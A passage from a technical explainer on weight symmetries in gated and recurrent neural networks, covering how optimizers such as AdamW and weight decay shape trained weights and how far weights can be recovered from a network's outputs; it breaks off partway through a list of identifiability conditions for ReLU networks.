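| Error in decoding value-key products from the memory neurons | $4.52\times10^{-8}$ |
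| Error in decoding queries from the query neurons | $2.06\times10^{-10}$ |
| Distance between the student's and teacher's polynomials | $3.73\times10^{-4}$ |

Each of the two decoding errors is the $1-R^2$ of a linear regression, the fraction of the variance that the best linear prediction leaves unexplained. The errors are tiny, so the teacher's value-key products and queries can be reconstructed almost exactly from the hidden neurons. But the errors don't show which teacher the student imitates, because the same neurons would give equally small errors for a different attention layer.

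The polynomial distance does depend on the teacher. For a single input vector, each teacher output is a polynomial of degree three, and each student output is a polynomial of degree at most four. Zucchet and colleagues computed the normalized distance between the teacher's and student's coefficient vectors for each output, then averaged over the four outputs. Because the coefficients determine a polynomial's value at every input, this comparison also covers inputs far larger than those in training.

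But it covers only one input vector at a time, and a student could pass it without implementing attention on longer sequences. Let $S$ be the running sum of $xx^\top$, and suppose that one of the student's outputs contained the extra term

$$S_{11}x_2-S_{12}x_1.$$

On the first input, this is $x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2x_1=0$, so the polynomial comparison would not detect it, but it equals 1 after the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decoding errors would not reveal it either, because the extra term changes only the output gate and the readout.

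The training loss rules out a sizeable error of this kind because it measures performance on whole sequences. For these two networks, a low loss is also evidence about inputs unlike those in training, although Zucchet and colleagues don't treat it that way. On sequences of a fixed length, both networks compute polynomials, and normally distributed inputs can take any value. If the expected loss were exactly zero, the two polynomials would therefore agree on every sequence of that length. With decay factors of exactly 0 and 1, the networks would also agree on longer sequences. The measured loss is not exactly zero, and small errors can grow on very large inputs. Still, the measurements together are convincing evidence that the student had learned the teacher's function to high accuracy.

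### Smaller students

The minimal student has 14 hidden neurons at $d=4$, but training a student of that size would probably fail. Zucchet and colleagues found that training succeeded only when the student had around twice as many neurons as the function requires, or about 28 here.

The students of the low-rank teachers exploited the low rank, since their loss dropped at about 42 hidden neurons rather than the 90 that a full-rank teacher would require. It is harder to tell whether they also used all the hidden neurons efficiently, because the paper decodes individual weights only for the student at $d=4$.

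### Regression and recall

Another experiment trained the network on in-context linear regression, without a teacher. Each sequence had its own random $3\times3$ matrix $W^*$ and contained 12 examples of a vector $x$ together with $y=W^*x$. The network then received a new $x$ and had to predict the corresponding $y$, which required inferring $W^*$ from the sequence while its weights stayed fixed. It had 80 hidden neurons and trained for 300,000 steps.

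The best that one linear self-attention layer can do on this task is a single step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a matrix of zeros. It predicts $\eta\sum_t y_tx_t^\top x$, and the best step size is

$$\eta=\frac{1}{12+3-0.2}\approx0.0676.$$

The student's loss was 0.0945, and the gradient step's was 0.0947. The exact expected loss of the best step, with the squared error halved and averaged over outputs, is $\tfrac12(1-12/14.8)\approx0.0946$. The reported values lie on either side of this, so the student's lower loss is probably sampling noise.

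The trained networks' polynomials also closely match those of the gradient step. The gradient step predicts three equal coefficients of 0.0676 for the first output, and the trained networks had 0.0681 or 0.0682, averaged over four runs. The other coefficients had a combined norm of only 0.0064. For this algorithm, the value matrix uses only $y$ and the key and query matrices use only $x$, so the low-rank bound is $3\times(3+1)=12$ hidden neurons, compared with 42 in the plain construction. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the student's size, the loss dropped at around the number the low-rank construction gives.

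Training gave a different result on associative recall, where the network sees eight pairs of symbols and must then name the partner of one of them. Each symbol is a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Linear attention can solve the task by using the first symbol of each pair as the key and the second as the value, but the trained student used another method.

The student assigned a code number to each possible first symbol and had one memory neuron for each possible answer. When a pair appeared, the memory neuron for its answer stored the code of the pair's first symbol. A single query neuron held the code of the symbol in the question, and the output gate computed each answer's score as the negative of the squared difference between this code and the answer's stored code. Suppose the answers A, B and C have stored the codes 2, 3 and 1, and the symbol in the question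 has the code 3. Their scores are −1, 0 and −4, so the student answers B.

This takes nine hidden neurons, whereas the low-rank bound for attention gives $8\times9=72$. It also computes a different function, because the scores contain squares of the memory neurons, which linear attention never produces. The paper's main text describes the algorithm as similar to linear attention's, but the appendix says that the solution differs. A side-gated student learned yet another function, which resembled attention but had extra negative terms that did not change which answer scored highest.

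The recall task leaves more room for such differences than the other two. One-hot inputs cover only a few points of the input space, and the correct answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that binary patterns may make identification harder. The attention function they decoded from the first student therefore resulted partly from the training data, which forced the student to match the teacher's numerical outputs in every direction of the input space.

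### How much of the pattern the function requires

Even for a fixed function, most symmetries turn sparse weights into dense ones. But some of the first student's block structure was unavoidable once only 14 hidden neurons remained. As in every minimal student, the memory neurons could not also carry linear terms, so their weights on the constant had to be zero. A neuron with a decay factor of 0.5 would add fading terms to the output, which would have to cancel because the teacher has none.

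The same reasoning explains much of the output gate. Write $m$ for the memory neurons and $q$ for the query neurons, and consider a product

$$(\alpha\cdot m+\beta\cdot q)(\gamma\cdot m+\delta\cdot q)$$

whose terms don't cancel against those of other products. Attention never multiplies two memory neurons, so either $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ must be zero. If $\alpha=0$, then $\delta$ must be zero too, because attention never multiplies two query neurons either. One row therefore uses only memory neurons and the other only query neurons. The three products that broke the pattern could do so because their unwanted terms cancelled.

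The function does not explain why so many neurons had dropped out, because with 100 hidden neurons the student could have stored the same sums several times, or given arbitrary weights to products that the readout ignored. Zucchet and colleagues report the zeros but don't test what caused them. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, but the following account of its role in their student is inferred from theory and from experiments on other networks.

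### What a penalty on squared weights favours

The simplest form of weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the training loss. This is an L2 penalty. It distinguishes between weights that compute the same function. For a gate row pair with rows $a$ and $b$, paired rescaling changes the penalty to

$$c^2\|a\|^2+\frac{\|b\|^2}{c^2}\;\ge\;2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|,$$

with equality when the two rescaled rows have the same length. The rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) have a penalty of $5+10=15$. Balancing them lowers it to 14.14, while multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the second by 10 raises it to 500.1. The penalty thus removes the freedom to choose the size of $c$, although the order of the two rows and their shared sign remain free.

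Each product in the output gate also has a readout column $d$. Let $p=\|d\|\,\|a\|\,\|b\|$ be the size of the whole contribution. Rescaling can change the three lengths but not $p$. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

$$\|d\|^2+\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2\;\ge\;3\,p^{2/3},$$

with equality when all three lengths are $p^{1/3}$. So once the three factors are balanced, the penalty on the weights acts as a penalty of $3p^{2/3}$ on the contribution.

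Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, proved the general version for networks in which every weight is a product of $D$ separate factors. An L2 penalty on the factors then has the same minima as a penalty with exponent $2/D$ on the products. The exponent matters most near zero:

| Size $p$ | One factor: $p^2$ | Two factors: $2p$ | Three factors: $3p^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
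| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

With one factor, the penalty is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks small weights without eliminating them. With three factors, its slope is $2p^{-1/3}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A contribution remains only if it reduces the error at a faster rate than this, so training drives very small contributions to zero.

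Duplicates also raise the penalty. Dividing a contribution equally among $k$ identical products multiplies the balanced penalty by $k^{1/3}$, an increase of 26% for two copies and 44% for three. This would explain why a student with 100 products used only a few. However, Zucchet and colleagues merged three of their student's products by hand, so the student had not reached the lowest penalty for its function. The sizes of several products add up to at least the size of the single product that could replace them, and the total of $3p^{2/3}$ over several products is higher than its value for one product of the same total size.

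This argument applies to whole products, not individual weights. Kolb and colleagues obtain zeros in individual weights because each weight has its own factors, whereas all the entries in a gate row share one partner row and one readout column. An L2 penalty can therefore drive a gate row and its partner row to zero, but it does not similarly tend to produce scattered zeros within a row. The requirements of the function better explain the zeros in the student's remaining rows.

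### Changes of basis that a penalty may leave free

A rotation preserves the sum of squares, so an L2 penalty can't always choose between a sparse basis and a dense one. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) studied losses that depend on two matrices only through their product $AB^\top$. They proved that every minimum with an L2 penalty satisfies $A^\top A=B^\top B$. This condition removes most of the freedom to stretch and shear the matrices, but we can still rotate the columns of both together.

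For the query neurons, the gate removes most of the rotations too. Each query neuron multiplies a linear function of the input by a constant, which gives a row $r_j$ of query weights for neuron $j$. The smallest penalty for weights that produce this row is $2\|r_j\|$. Rotating the query neurons doesn't change the lengths of the output gate's rows, but it can change the sum of the lengths $\|r_j\|$. For the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the input gate's penalty is $2(3+1)=8$. After a rotation by 45°, both rows have length $\sqrt5$, and the penalty rises to 8.94.

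The sum of the lengths is smallest when the rows are perpendicular. If an L2 penalty determined the final weights, the student's four query rows should therefore be perpendicular, apart from the effect of incomplete training. Zucchet and colleagues don't report whether they are, but anyone with the trained weights could check.

Some memory neurons can still rotate freely. Suppose two of them receive $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1^2-x_2^2)$. For every angle $\theta$, the mixture

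$$\cos\theta\;x_1x_2+\sin\theta\;\tfrac12(x_1^2-x_2^2)$$

is again a single product of two linear expressions, and its balanced rows have the same lengths. If we replace the two neurons by a rotated pair and adjust the output gate, neither the function nor the penalty changes. An L2 penalty would not by itself select the angle with the fewest nonzero weights.

### What gradient flow conserves

Without weight decay, the initial imbalance between two paired rows persists. To see why, consider gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss $L$ does not change when we replace $a$ and $b$ by $ca$ and $b/c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

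$$a\cdot\nabla_aL-b\cdot\nabla_bL=0.$$

Under gradient flow, $\dot a=-\nabla_aL$ and $\dot b=-\nabla_bL$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2\big)=-2\,(a\cdot\nabla_aL-b\cdot\nabla_bL)=0.$$

If the squared lengths of $a$ and $b$ start at 9 and 1, their difference stays at 8. Training can eliminate the product by shrinking $b$ to zero, but $a$ will then have a squared length of 8. The same argument applies to a row and the readout column of its product.

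With an L2 penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2)$, each row also shrinks at a rate $\mu$, and the difference becomes

$$\|a(t)\|^2-\|b(t)\|^2=e^{-2\mu t}\big(\|a(0)\|^2-\|b(0)\|^2\big).$$

Kobayashi and colleagues derive the corresponding law for the whole matrix $A^\top A-B^\top B$. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) found that only some of the symmetries they studied lead to a conservation law under gradient flow.

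### Why AdamW follows neither law

Adam breaks the first law because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In a network that multiplies two weights $a$ and $b$, with the loss $\tfrac12(ab)^2$, the gradients at $a=2$ and $b=0.5$ are 0.5 and 2. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by 0.005 and 0.02, but Adam's first step moves both by 0.01.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $a^2-b^2$ | $\lvert a\rvert-\lvert b\rvert$ |
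|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| After gradient descent | 1.995 | 0.48 | 3.7496 | 1.515 |
| After Adam | 1.99 | 0.49 | 3.72 | 1.5 |

Gradient descent changes the difference of squares very slightly because its step size is finite. Adam changes it much more, but in this example keeps the difference of absolute values constant. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found that a continuous version of Adam also conserves this quantity when each factor is a single number. Its numerical search found no conserved quantities for larger two-layer linear networks or for attention layers.

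The exponential law for weight decay fails for the same reason. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives such laws for low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a product of two small matrices to its weights. It concludes that none of these laws describes AdamW.

Adam's path also depends on which of several equivalent networks it starts from. In the example with two numbers, Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, compares a start at $(1,1)$ with one at $(c,1/c)$. Both give the output 1. After one Adam step with learning rate $\eta$, the outputs differ by

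$$\eta\,(c+1/c-2),$$

which is about 0.098 for $c=100$ and $\eta=0.001$. Kim also tested this in a language model with 123.8 million parameters. Rescaling pairs of matrices in a saved copy barely changed its validation loss, but when training resumed, the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling. Balancing the pairs again removed almost all of this difference.

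Rotations affect Adam as well. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that started with the same function but with rotated query and key matrices. Under ordinary gradient descent, the two copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged from each other at the first step, and by the end of training their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. Adam keeps two copies equivalent only if their starting weights differ by reorderings and sign flips.

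AdamW therefore behaves differently in a dense basis than in a sparse one, even when the loss and penalty are the same in both. This could help explain the student's sparse weights, but Singh's results don't show that Adam favours zeros. In his experiments on recovering a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, Adam found higher-rank solutions than gradient descent did.

### Was the weight decay strong enough?

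Some evidence suggests that weight decay balances matrices under AdamW in practice. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained small transformers with AdamW, the imbalance vanished, and it did so faster with stronger decay. In the published weights of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, paired query and key rows had nearly equal lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that when AdamW converges, the points it reaches can approximate those reached with an L2 penalty. But the usual decay coefficient for large transformers is 0.1, a thousand times the value Zucchet and colleagues used.

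In the version of AdamW that Kobayashi and colleagues and Kim write down, each step multiplies a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient. The learning rate in the teacher-student experiment averaged about $5\times10^{-4}$, so over the whole of training the exponent is

$$780{,}000\times(5\times10^{-4})\times10^{-4}\approx0.039.$$

If AdamW multiplies the decay by the base learning rate, a weight that received no gradient would have lost only about 4% of its value, far too little to turn unused rows into zeros. Some versions of AdamW omit that multiplication, and the same weight would then shrink by a factor of about $e^{-39}$, to roughly $10^{-17}$ of its initial value. Zucchet and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so weight decay could explain the zeros or have contributed almost nothing to them.

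Noise in the gradients could also have produced the zeros. If both rows of a pair are zero, neither receives any gradient from the loss, so they stay at zero. Near that point, each training batch approximately multiplies the rows by a random factor. Suppose the factor alternates between 1.5 and 0.6. Its average is above 1, but two steps together multiply the rows by 0.9, so they shrink. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves that such noise can draw weights towards zero without weight decay if the learning rate is high enough, and reports that this also happens with optimizers like Adam.

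The student had noisy gradients early in training because every batch contained new sequences. This noise would have faded as the loss approached zero, so it can explain the disappearance of the surplus rows only if most of them vanished before then. Retraining the student with the decay coefficient set to zero would distinguish between the two explanations.

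## Do LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba and similar networks have the same symmetries?

Unlike the network Zucchet and colleagues studied, most gated networks in practical use apply a nonlinear function in the gate. A gated linear unit (GLU) computes $\sigma(Ax)\odot(Bx)$, where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid. Many language models use a variant called SwiGLU, which replaces the sigmoid with SiLU, the function $z\cdot\text{sigmoid}(z)$. As before, a matrix $D$ takes weighted sums of the products.

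### What a nonlinear gate changes

For the earlier gate row pair, $a=(1,2)$ and $b=(3,-1)$, the branches give 4 and 5 at the input $(2,1)$. The table shows $\sigma(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$ before and after three changes. In the last column, the readout weight is divided by 10 to compensate.

| $\sigma$ | Original | Rows exchanged | $10a$ and $b/10$ | $10b$ and readout ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
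| ReLU | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sigmoid | 4.910 | 3.973 | 0.500 | 4.910 |
| SiLU | 19.640 | 19.866 | 20.000 | 19.640 |

With ReLU, exchanging the branches leaves the product unchanged here only because both branches are positive. At the input (1, −1), the branches give −1 and 4, so the product is 0 before the exchange and −4 after it.

Breslow gives the general argument that the exchange works only if $\sigma(u)v=\sigma(v)u$ for all $u$ and $v$, which makes $\sigma(z)/z$ constant and $\sigma$ therefore linear. Paired rescaling needs $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$. ReLU satisfies this for positive $c$, but *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) points out that the sigmoid, SiLU and GELU (a similar smooth function) satisfy it only for $c=1$. Allowing a different compensating factor $k$ would not help the sigmoid. If $\sigma(cz)=k\,\sigma(z)$ for all $z$, then setting $z=0$ gives $k=1$,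 and therefore $c=1$.

The last column works for every $\sigma$ because $b$ enters linearly. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, counts this SwiGLU rescaling among the exact continuous symmetries that an optimizer should respect. A unit with a sigmoid or SiLU gate therefore has one continuous freedom, while a row pair with a linear gate has two, and $n$ units have $n!$ discrete versions instead of $2^n\,n!$.

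Negating the gate row is almost a symmetry for the sigmoid. Since $\text{sigmoid}(-z)=1-\text{sigmoid}(z)$, the product becomes $b\cdot x$ minus its old value. A separate linear path could correct for the $b\cdot x$ term, but a GLU layer has none. If several units share the same gate row, their row pairs can still be mixed, as in linear gates, because $\sigma(a\cdot x)$ factors out of their sum.

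### Plain recurrent networks

For recurrent networks without gates, there is a theorem that settles the matter. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, study

$$h_t=\Lambda h_{t-1}+\sigma(Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t),\qquad y_t=Ch_t,$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the state starts at zero. They assume that:

- $\sigma$ is smooth and odd, has a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives at 0, and flattens out for large arguments, as tanh does;
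- no row of $B$ is zero, and no two rows are equal or opposite;
- every neuron has a nonzero weight to at least one output;
- the columns of $B$, $(\Lambda+A)B$, $(\Lambda+A)^2B$ and so on span the whole state space.

Almost all weights meet the last three conditions. Two such networks have the same outputs only if we can turn one into the other by reordering neurons and flipping their signs. Flipping a neuron's sign negates its value and adjusts its incoming and outgoing weights to match. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n\,n!$ of these symmetries and no continuous ones.

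The proof recovers the matrices one after another. The first output is $C\sigma(Bx_1)$, a weighted sum of terms of the form $\sigma(v\cdot x_1)$. These terms are linearly independent when no two of the vectors $v$ are equal or opposite, so two networks can produce the same first output only if their terms match, which fixes $B$ and $C$ up to order and sign. A very large second input then saturates $\sigma$, so the first input can affect the second output only through $\Lambda$. The proof then uses the last assumption to determine $A$ from what remains.

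The condition on derivatives rules out polynomials, which is why the gated linear recurrent network differs. A rotation can turn a sum of squares into a different sum of squares with the same value, but a sum of tanh terms has essentially one decomposition. Albertini and Sontag contrast their result with linear systems, where every change of basis is allowed.

In a second paper, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, they drop $\Lambda$ and allow any initial state. The outputs determine this state up to the same reordering and sign changes. The network must be observable, meaning that for any two different initial states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. This condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because without it two different initial states would give the same outputs with identical weights. *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*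 (Defourneau and Petreczky, 2019) later gave conditions for a continuous-time network of this kind to be minimal, with fewer restrictions on the weight matrices.

Theorems that hold for "almost all weights" may not cover trained weights. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, notes that such theorems leave out networks with redundant neurons, and that training doesn't select weights at random. He analyses the excluded cases for feedforward tanh networks with one hidden layer. Without redundancy, the equivalence class consists of isolated points. A single spare neuron connects them all, because we can copy another neuron's incoming weights to the spare one, gradually shift the outgoing weight across, and then clear the original. If at least half of the neurons are redundant, at most seven straight segments join any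 two members of the class, and the student network of Zucchet and colleagues was far more redundant than that.

### LSTMs and GRUs

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) have gates that read the previous hidden state. *Federated Learning of Models Pre-Trained on Different Features with Consensus Graphs* (2023) writes the GRU as

$$z_t=\text{sigmoid}(W_zx_t+U_zh_{t-1}+b_z),\qquad r_t=\text{sigmoid}(W_rx_t+U_rh_{t-1}+b_r),$$

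$$n_t=\tanh\big(W_nx_t+U_n(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+b_n\big),\qquad h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot n_t.$$

We reorder the units by permuting the rows of all three $W$ matrices and biases, both the rows and the columns of all three $U$ matrices, and the columns of any other weight matrix applied to $h_t$.

Sign flips require more care, because the candidate $n_t$ has to change sign while the gates $z_t$ and $r_t$ stay the same. Let $Q$ be a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. Because tanh is odd, the following replacements turn $h_t$ into $Qh_t$:

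$$W_n\to QW_n,\quad b_n\to Qb_n,\quad U_n\to QU_nQ,\quad U_z\to U_zQ,\quad U_r\to U_rQ.$$

The next layer's matrix then needs a factor $Q$ on the right. As a check, we can feed the input 1 twice to a single unit with $W_n=U_n=U_z=U_r=1$ and all other weights zero.

| Weights | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3808 | 0.6545 |
| $W_n$, $U_z$ and $U_r$ negated | −0.3808 | −0.6545 |
| Only $W_n$ negated | −0.3808 | −0.5588 |

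The third version goes wrong at the second step, when the gates first read a nonzero state.

The LSTM keeps a separate cell state $c_t$. Its forget, input and output gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are sigmoids of $W x_t+R h_{t-1}+b$, each with its own weights, as in *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021). The candidate $g_t$ has the same form with tanh in place of the sigmoid, and

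$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what we must permute together to reorder an LSTM's units: the rows of all eight weight matrices and the matching biases, the columns of the four $R$ matrices, and the columns of the next layer's input matrices. Sign flips work as in the GRU. We negate the unit's row in the candidate's weights and bias, and its column in all four $R$ matrices and the next layer's input matrices. The unit's diagonal entry in the candidate's $R$ is negated twice, so it stays the same. These changes flip the signs of the unit's $c_t$ and $h_t$ but leave the gates unchanged. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) uses the same fact to build LSTMs and GRUs that give mirrored outputs for mirrored body poses, with gates that don't change under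 negation.

LSTMs and GRUs have no obvious continuous symmetry. Doubling a GRU unit's value would require a candidate twice as large, but no constant $c$ makes $\tanh(cz)$ equal to $2\tanh(z)$ for all $z$. With $c = 2$, the two are nearly equal when $z$ is small. For example, $2\tanh(0.01)$ and $\tanh(0.02)$ differ by only 0.01%. An LSTM or GRU that operates in this range can be rescaled with little effect on its output, although the symmetry isn't exact.

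None of these works proves that reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries of an LSTM or GRU, and such a theorem does not seem to have been published. The recurrent results in Farrugia-Roberts's survey of the field are all by Albertini and Sontag. Their proof doesn't carry over directly, since the first hidden state of an LSTM is already

$$\text{sigmoid}(W_ox+b_o)\odot\tanh\!\big(\text{sigmoid}(W_ix+b_i)\odot\tanh(W_gx+b_g)\big).$$

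One would have to prove that these more complicated terms are linearly independent too, though this seems likely to hold for almost all weights.

### Linear recurrences with gates

Most newer recurrent models return to a state update that is linear in the state. Many compute its coefficients from the inputs:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tu_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t.$$

In attention terms, $B_t$ is the key, $u_t$ the value and $C_t$ the query. A constant change of basis $P$ is a parameter symmetry only if some setting of the weights produces $PA_tP^{-1}$, $PB_t$ and $C_tP^{-1}$ for every input. Rochau classifies the matrices $A_t$ by whether one constant basis makes all of them diagonal. Whether a change of basis is a parameter symmetry also depends on how the model computes $B_t$ and $C_t$, so this classification doesn't settle it.

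The next table combines Rochau's classification with the standard equations of each model. LRU is the linear recurrent unit, GLA is gated linear attention, and xLSTM-7B is a language model built from a linear relative of the LSTM.

| Model | Do state coordinates share a decay factor? | Do the updates $A_t$ commute? | Operations between the projections and $B_t$, $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | No | Yes | None, as $B$ and $C$ are constant |
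| Mamba 1 | No | Yes | None |
| GLA | No | Yes | None |
| xLSTM-7B | Yes, within a head | Yes | None |
| Mamba 2 | Yes, within a head | Yes | Convolution, SiLU |
| Mamba 3 | Yes, but pairs rotate by different angles | Yes | Normalization, learned gains and biases |
| DeltaNet | It has no decay, only erasure | No | Convolution, SiLU, scaling to unit length |
| RWKV-7 | No | No | Scaling to unit length, for erasure only |

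Mamba 1 also has a convolution and a SiLU, but they come before the projections that produce $B_t$ and $C_t$, so they don't break the symmetry.

**Unequal decay.** The LRU, Mamba 1 and GLA are diagonal recurrences with distinct decay factors, so their state coordinates can only be reordered and rescaled without changing the output. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses rescaling to set a related model's input weights to 1, which removes them as parameters, as Kalman did for linear systems. The LRU's state is complex-valued, so each coordinate can be multiplied by any nonzero complex number. Replacing a coordinate's decay factor and weights with their complex conjugates also leaves the real output unchanged.

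**Shared decay.** If a head multiplies its whole state by one number, every $P$ commutes with the update. xLSTM-7B computes keys and queries by plain linear maps, so they can be changed together as freely as in linear attention. Mamba 2 has the same kind of update but applies SiLU to $B_t$ and $C_t$, which leaves only reordering of the coordinates. For example, if a new coordinate is the sum of two old ones whose projections give 1 and 2, its value should be $\text{SiLU}(1)+\text{SiLU}(2)=2.49$, but adding the rows of the projection gives $\text{SiLU}(3)=2.86$.

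Mamba 3 drops the convolution and normalizes $B_t$ and $C_t$ instead. The normalization alone would block rescaling of single coordinates, but the learned gains come after it, and they and the biases can absorb the factor. In the configuration that Rochau reproduces, half of the coordinates rotate in pairs. The two coordinates of a pair must share a factor, because with different factors the transformation would no longer be a rotation.

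**Updates that don't commute.** Before it writes, DeltaNet erases part of the state along the current key $k$, using the update $I-\beta kk^\top$. The order of two erasures usually matters. With $\beta=1$, erasing the state (0, 1) first along (1, 0) and then along the diagonal gives (−0.5, 0.5), while the opposite order gives (0, 0.5). No constant basis makes both updates diagonal, but this alone doesn't rule out every change of basis. A rotation $R$ turns $I-\beta kk^\top$ into $I-\beta(Rk)(Rk)^\top$, which is another update of the same form. The erasure rule therefore allows rotations and reflections, but not stretching. The convolution and SiLU on the keys and queries reduce these to reorderings. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor common to all coordinates, which doesn't change the allowed transformations.

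RWKV-7 combines erasure with a separate decay factor for each coordinate, which rules out rotations. Single coordinates can't be rescaled either, because the erasure term contains the same key twice, and rescaling would multiply one copy and divide the other. Sign flips are still possible, since multiplying by −1 is the same as dividing by −1 and no activation acts on the keys and queries. We can also multiply a head's key matrix by $s$ and divide its query matrix by $s$, because the erasure key always has unit length.

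The components that block a change of basis also add some redundancy. The convolutions in these models filter each channel separately, so we can multiply a channel's projection row by $s$ and divide its filter by $s$ without changing the output. Shirodkar lists a similar freedom for normalization layers, where a change to the learned scales can be cancelled in the next matrix. Kozyra and Bronstein note that when two matrices have nothing nonlinear between them, every invertible change of the intermediate basis is a symmetry. Mamba 1 uses such a pair to compute its step sizes, which control the decay, and the pair's intermediate width is one sixteenth of the model's width. At a model width of 2,048, this gives $128^2=16{,}384$ continuous freedoms per layer, compared with 16 from rescaling the usual 16 state coordinates.

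The last table omits these additional freedoms, and for the linear recurrences it covers only the state coordinates. Except for the plain tanh network, the lists come from the equations, without a proof that they are complete.

| Architecture | Continuous symmetries | Discrete symmetries | What removes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gate | Two factors per row pair, sometimes mixing | Row exchange, reordering | – |
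| GLU, SwiGLU | One factor per unit | Reordering | Sigmoid or SiLU on one branch |
| Plain tanh network | None | Reordering, sign flips | tanh |
| LSTM, GRU | None known | Reordering, sign flips | tanh and sigmoid gates |
| LRU | One complex factor per coordinate | Reordering, conjugation | Unequal decay |
| Mamba 1, GLA | One factor per coordinate | Reordering | Unequal decay |
| xLSTM-7B | Any change of key-query basis | Reordering and sign flips, as special cases | – |
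| Mamba 2 | None | Reordering | Convolution and SiLU |
| Mamba 3 | One factor per unrotated coordinate or rotating pair | Reordering of coordinates and pairs | Unequal angles, normalization |
| DeltaNet | None | Reordering | Erasure rule, convolution and SiLU |
| RWKV-7 | One factor per head | Reordering, sign flips | Unequal decay, erasure rule |

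## Can weights be recovered from a network's outputs?

At best, a network's outputs alone determine its weights up to symmetry. Researchers have achieved this, or come close to it, for several kinds of network. For linear systems, a complete method has existed since 1966.

### Linear systems

B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman showed how to construct a linear system from its impulse response, which is the sequence of outputs after a single input of 1 followed by zeros. For the recurrence $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bu_t$ with output $y_t=Ch_t$, the response after $k$ steps is $G_k=CA^kB$. With two state variables, we arrange the first four responses in two matrices, the second of which starts one step later:

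$$H=\begin{pmatrix}G_0&G_1\\G_1&G_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}C\\CA\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}B&AB\end{pmatrix},\qquad H'=\begin{pmatrix}G_1&G_2\\G_2&G_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}C\\CA\end{pmatrix}A\begin{pmatrix}B&AB\end{pmatrix}.$$

We don't know the two true factors of $H$, but we can choose any invertible matrices $L$ and $R$ such that $H=LR$. These differ from the true factors only by some invertible matrix $P$, so $L^{-1}H'R^{-1}=PAP^{-1}$. The first column of $R$ is $PB$, and the first row of $L$ is $CP^{-1}$. This recovers the system up to a change of basis, and our choice of $L$ and $R$ determines the basis.

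Suppose two neurons have decay factors 1 and 0.5, input weights of 1, and readout weights 2 and 4. The response is 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. If $L$ is the identity and $R=H$, the method gives

$$A'=H'H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B'=\begin{pmatrix}6\\4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

These matrices look very different from the original ones but produce the same response. The eigenvalues of $A'$ are 1 and 0.5, so we recover the decay factors. We recover only the products of the input and readout weights, which are 2 and 4. We don't need to know the number of state variables in advance, because a larger matrix of responses still has rank 2.

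### ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. At a boundary between regions, a neuron switches on or off, and the boundary's position determines that neuron's weights and bias up to scale. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these boundaries to recover the parameters of small networks to floating-point precision. The networks were fully connected, had only a few layers and ran in 64-bit arithmetic. Even then, the recovered weights were functionally equivalent to the stored ones but not identical.

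Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, proved when the outputs determine the weights. Suppose two networks with the same layer widths agree on a set $\Omega$ of inputs. Then one is a reordered and positively rescaled version of the other if both meet the following conditions at every hidden layer:

- The weight matrix has full row rank, so no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it.
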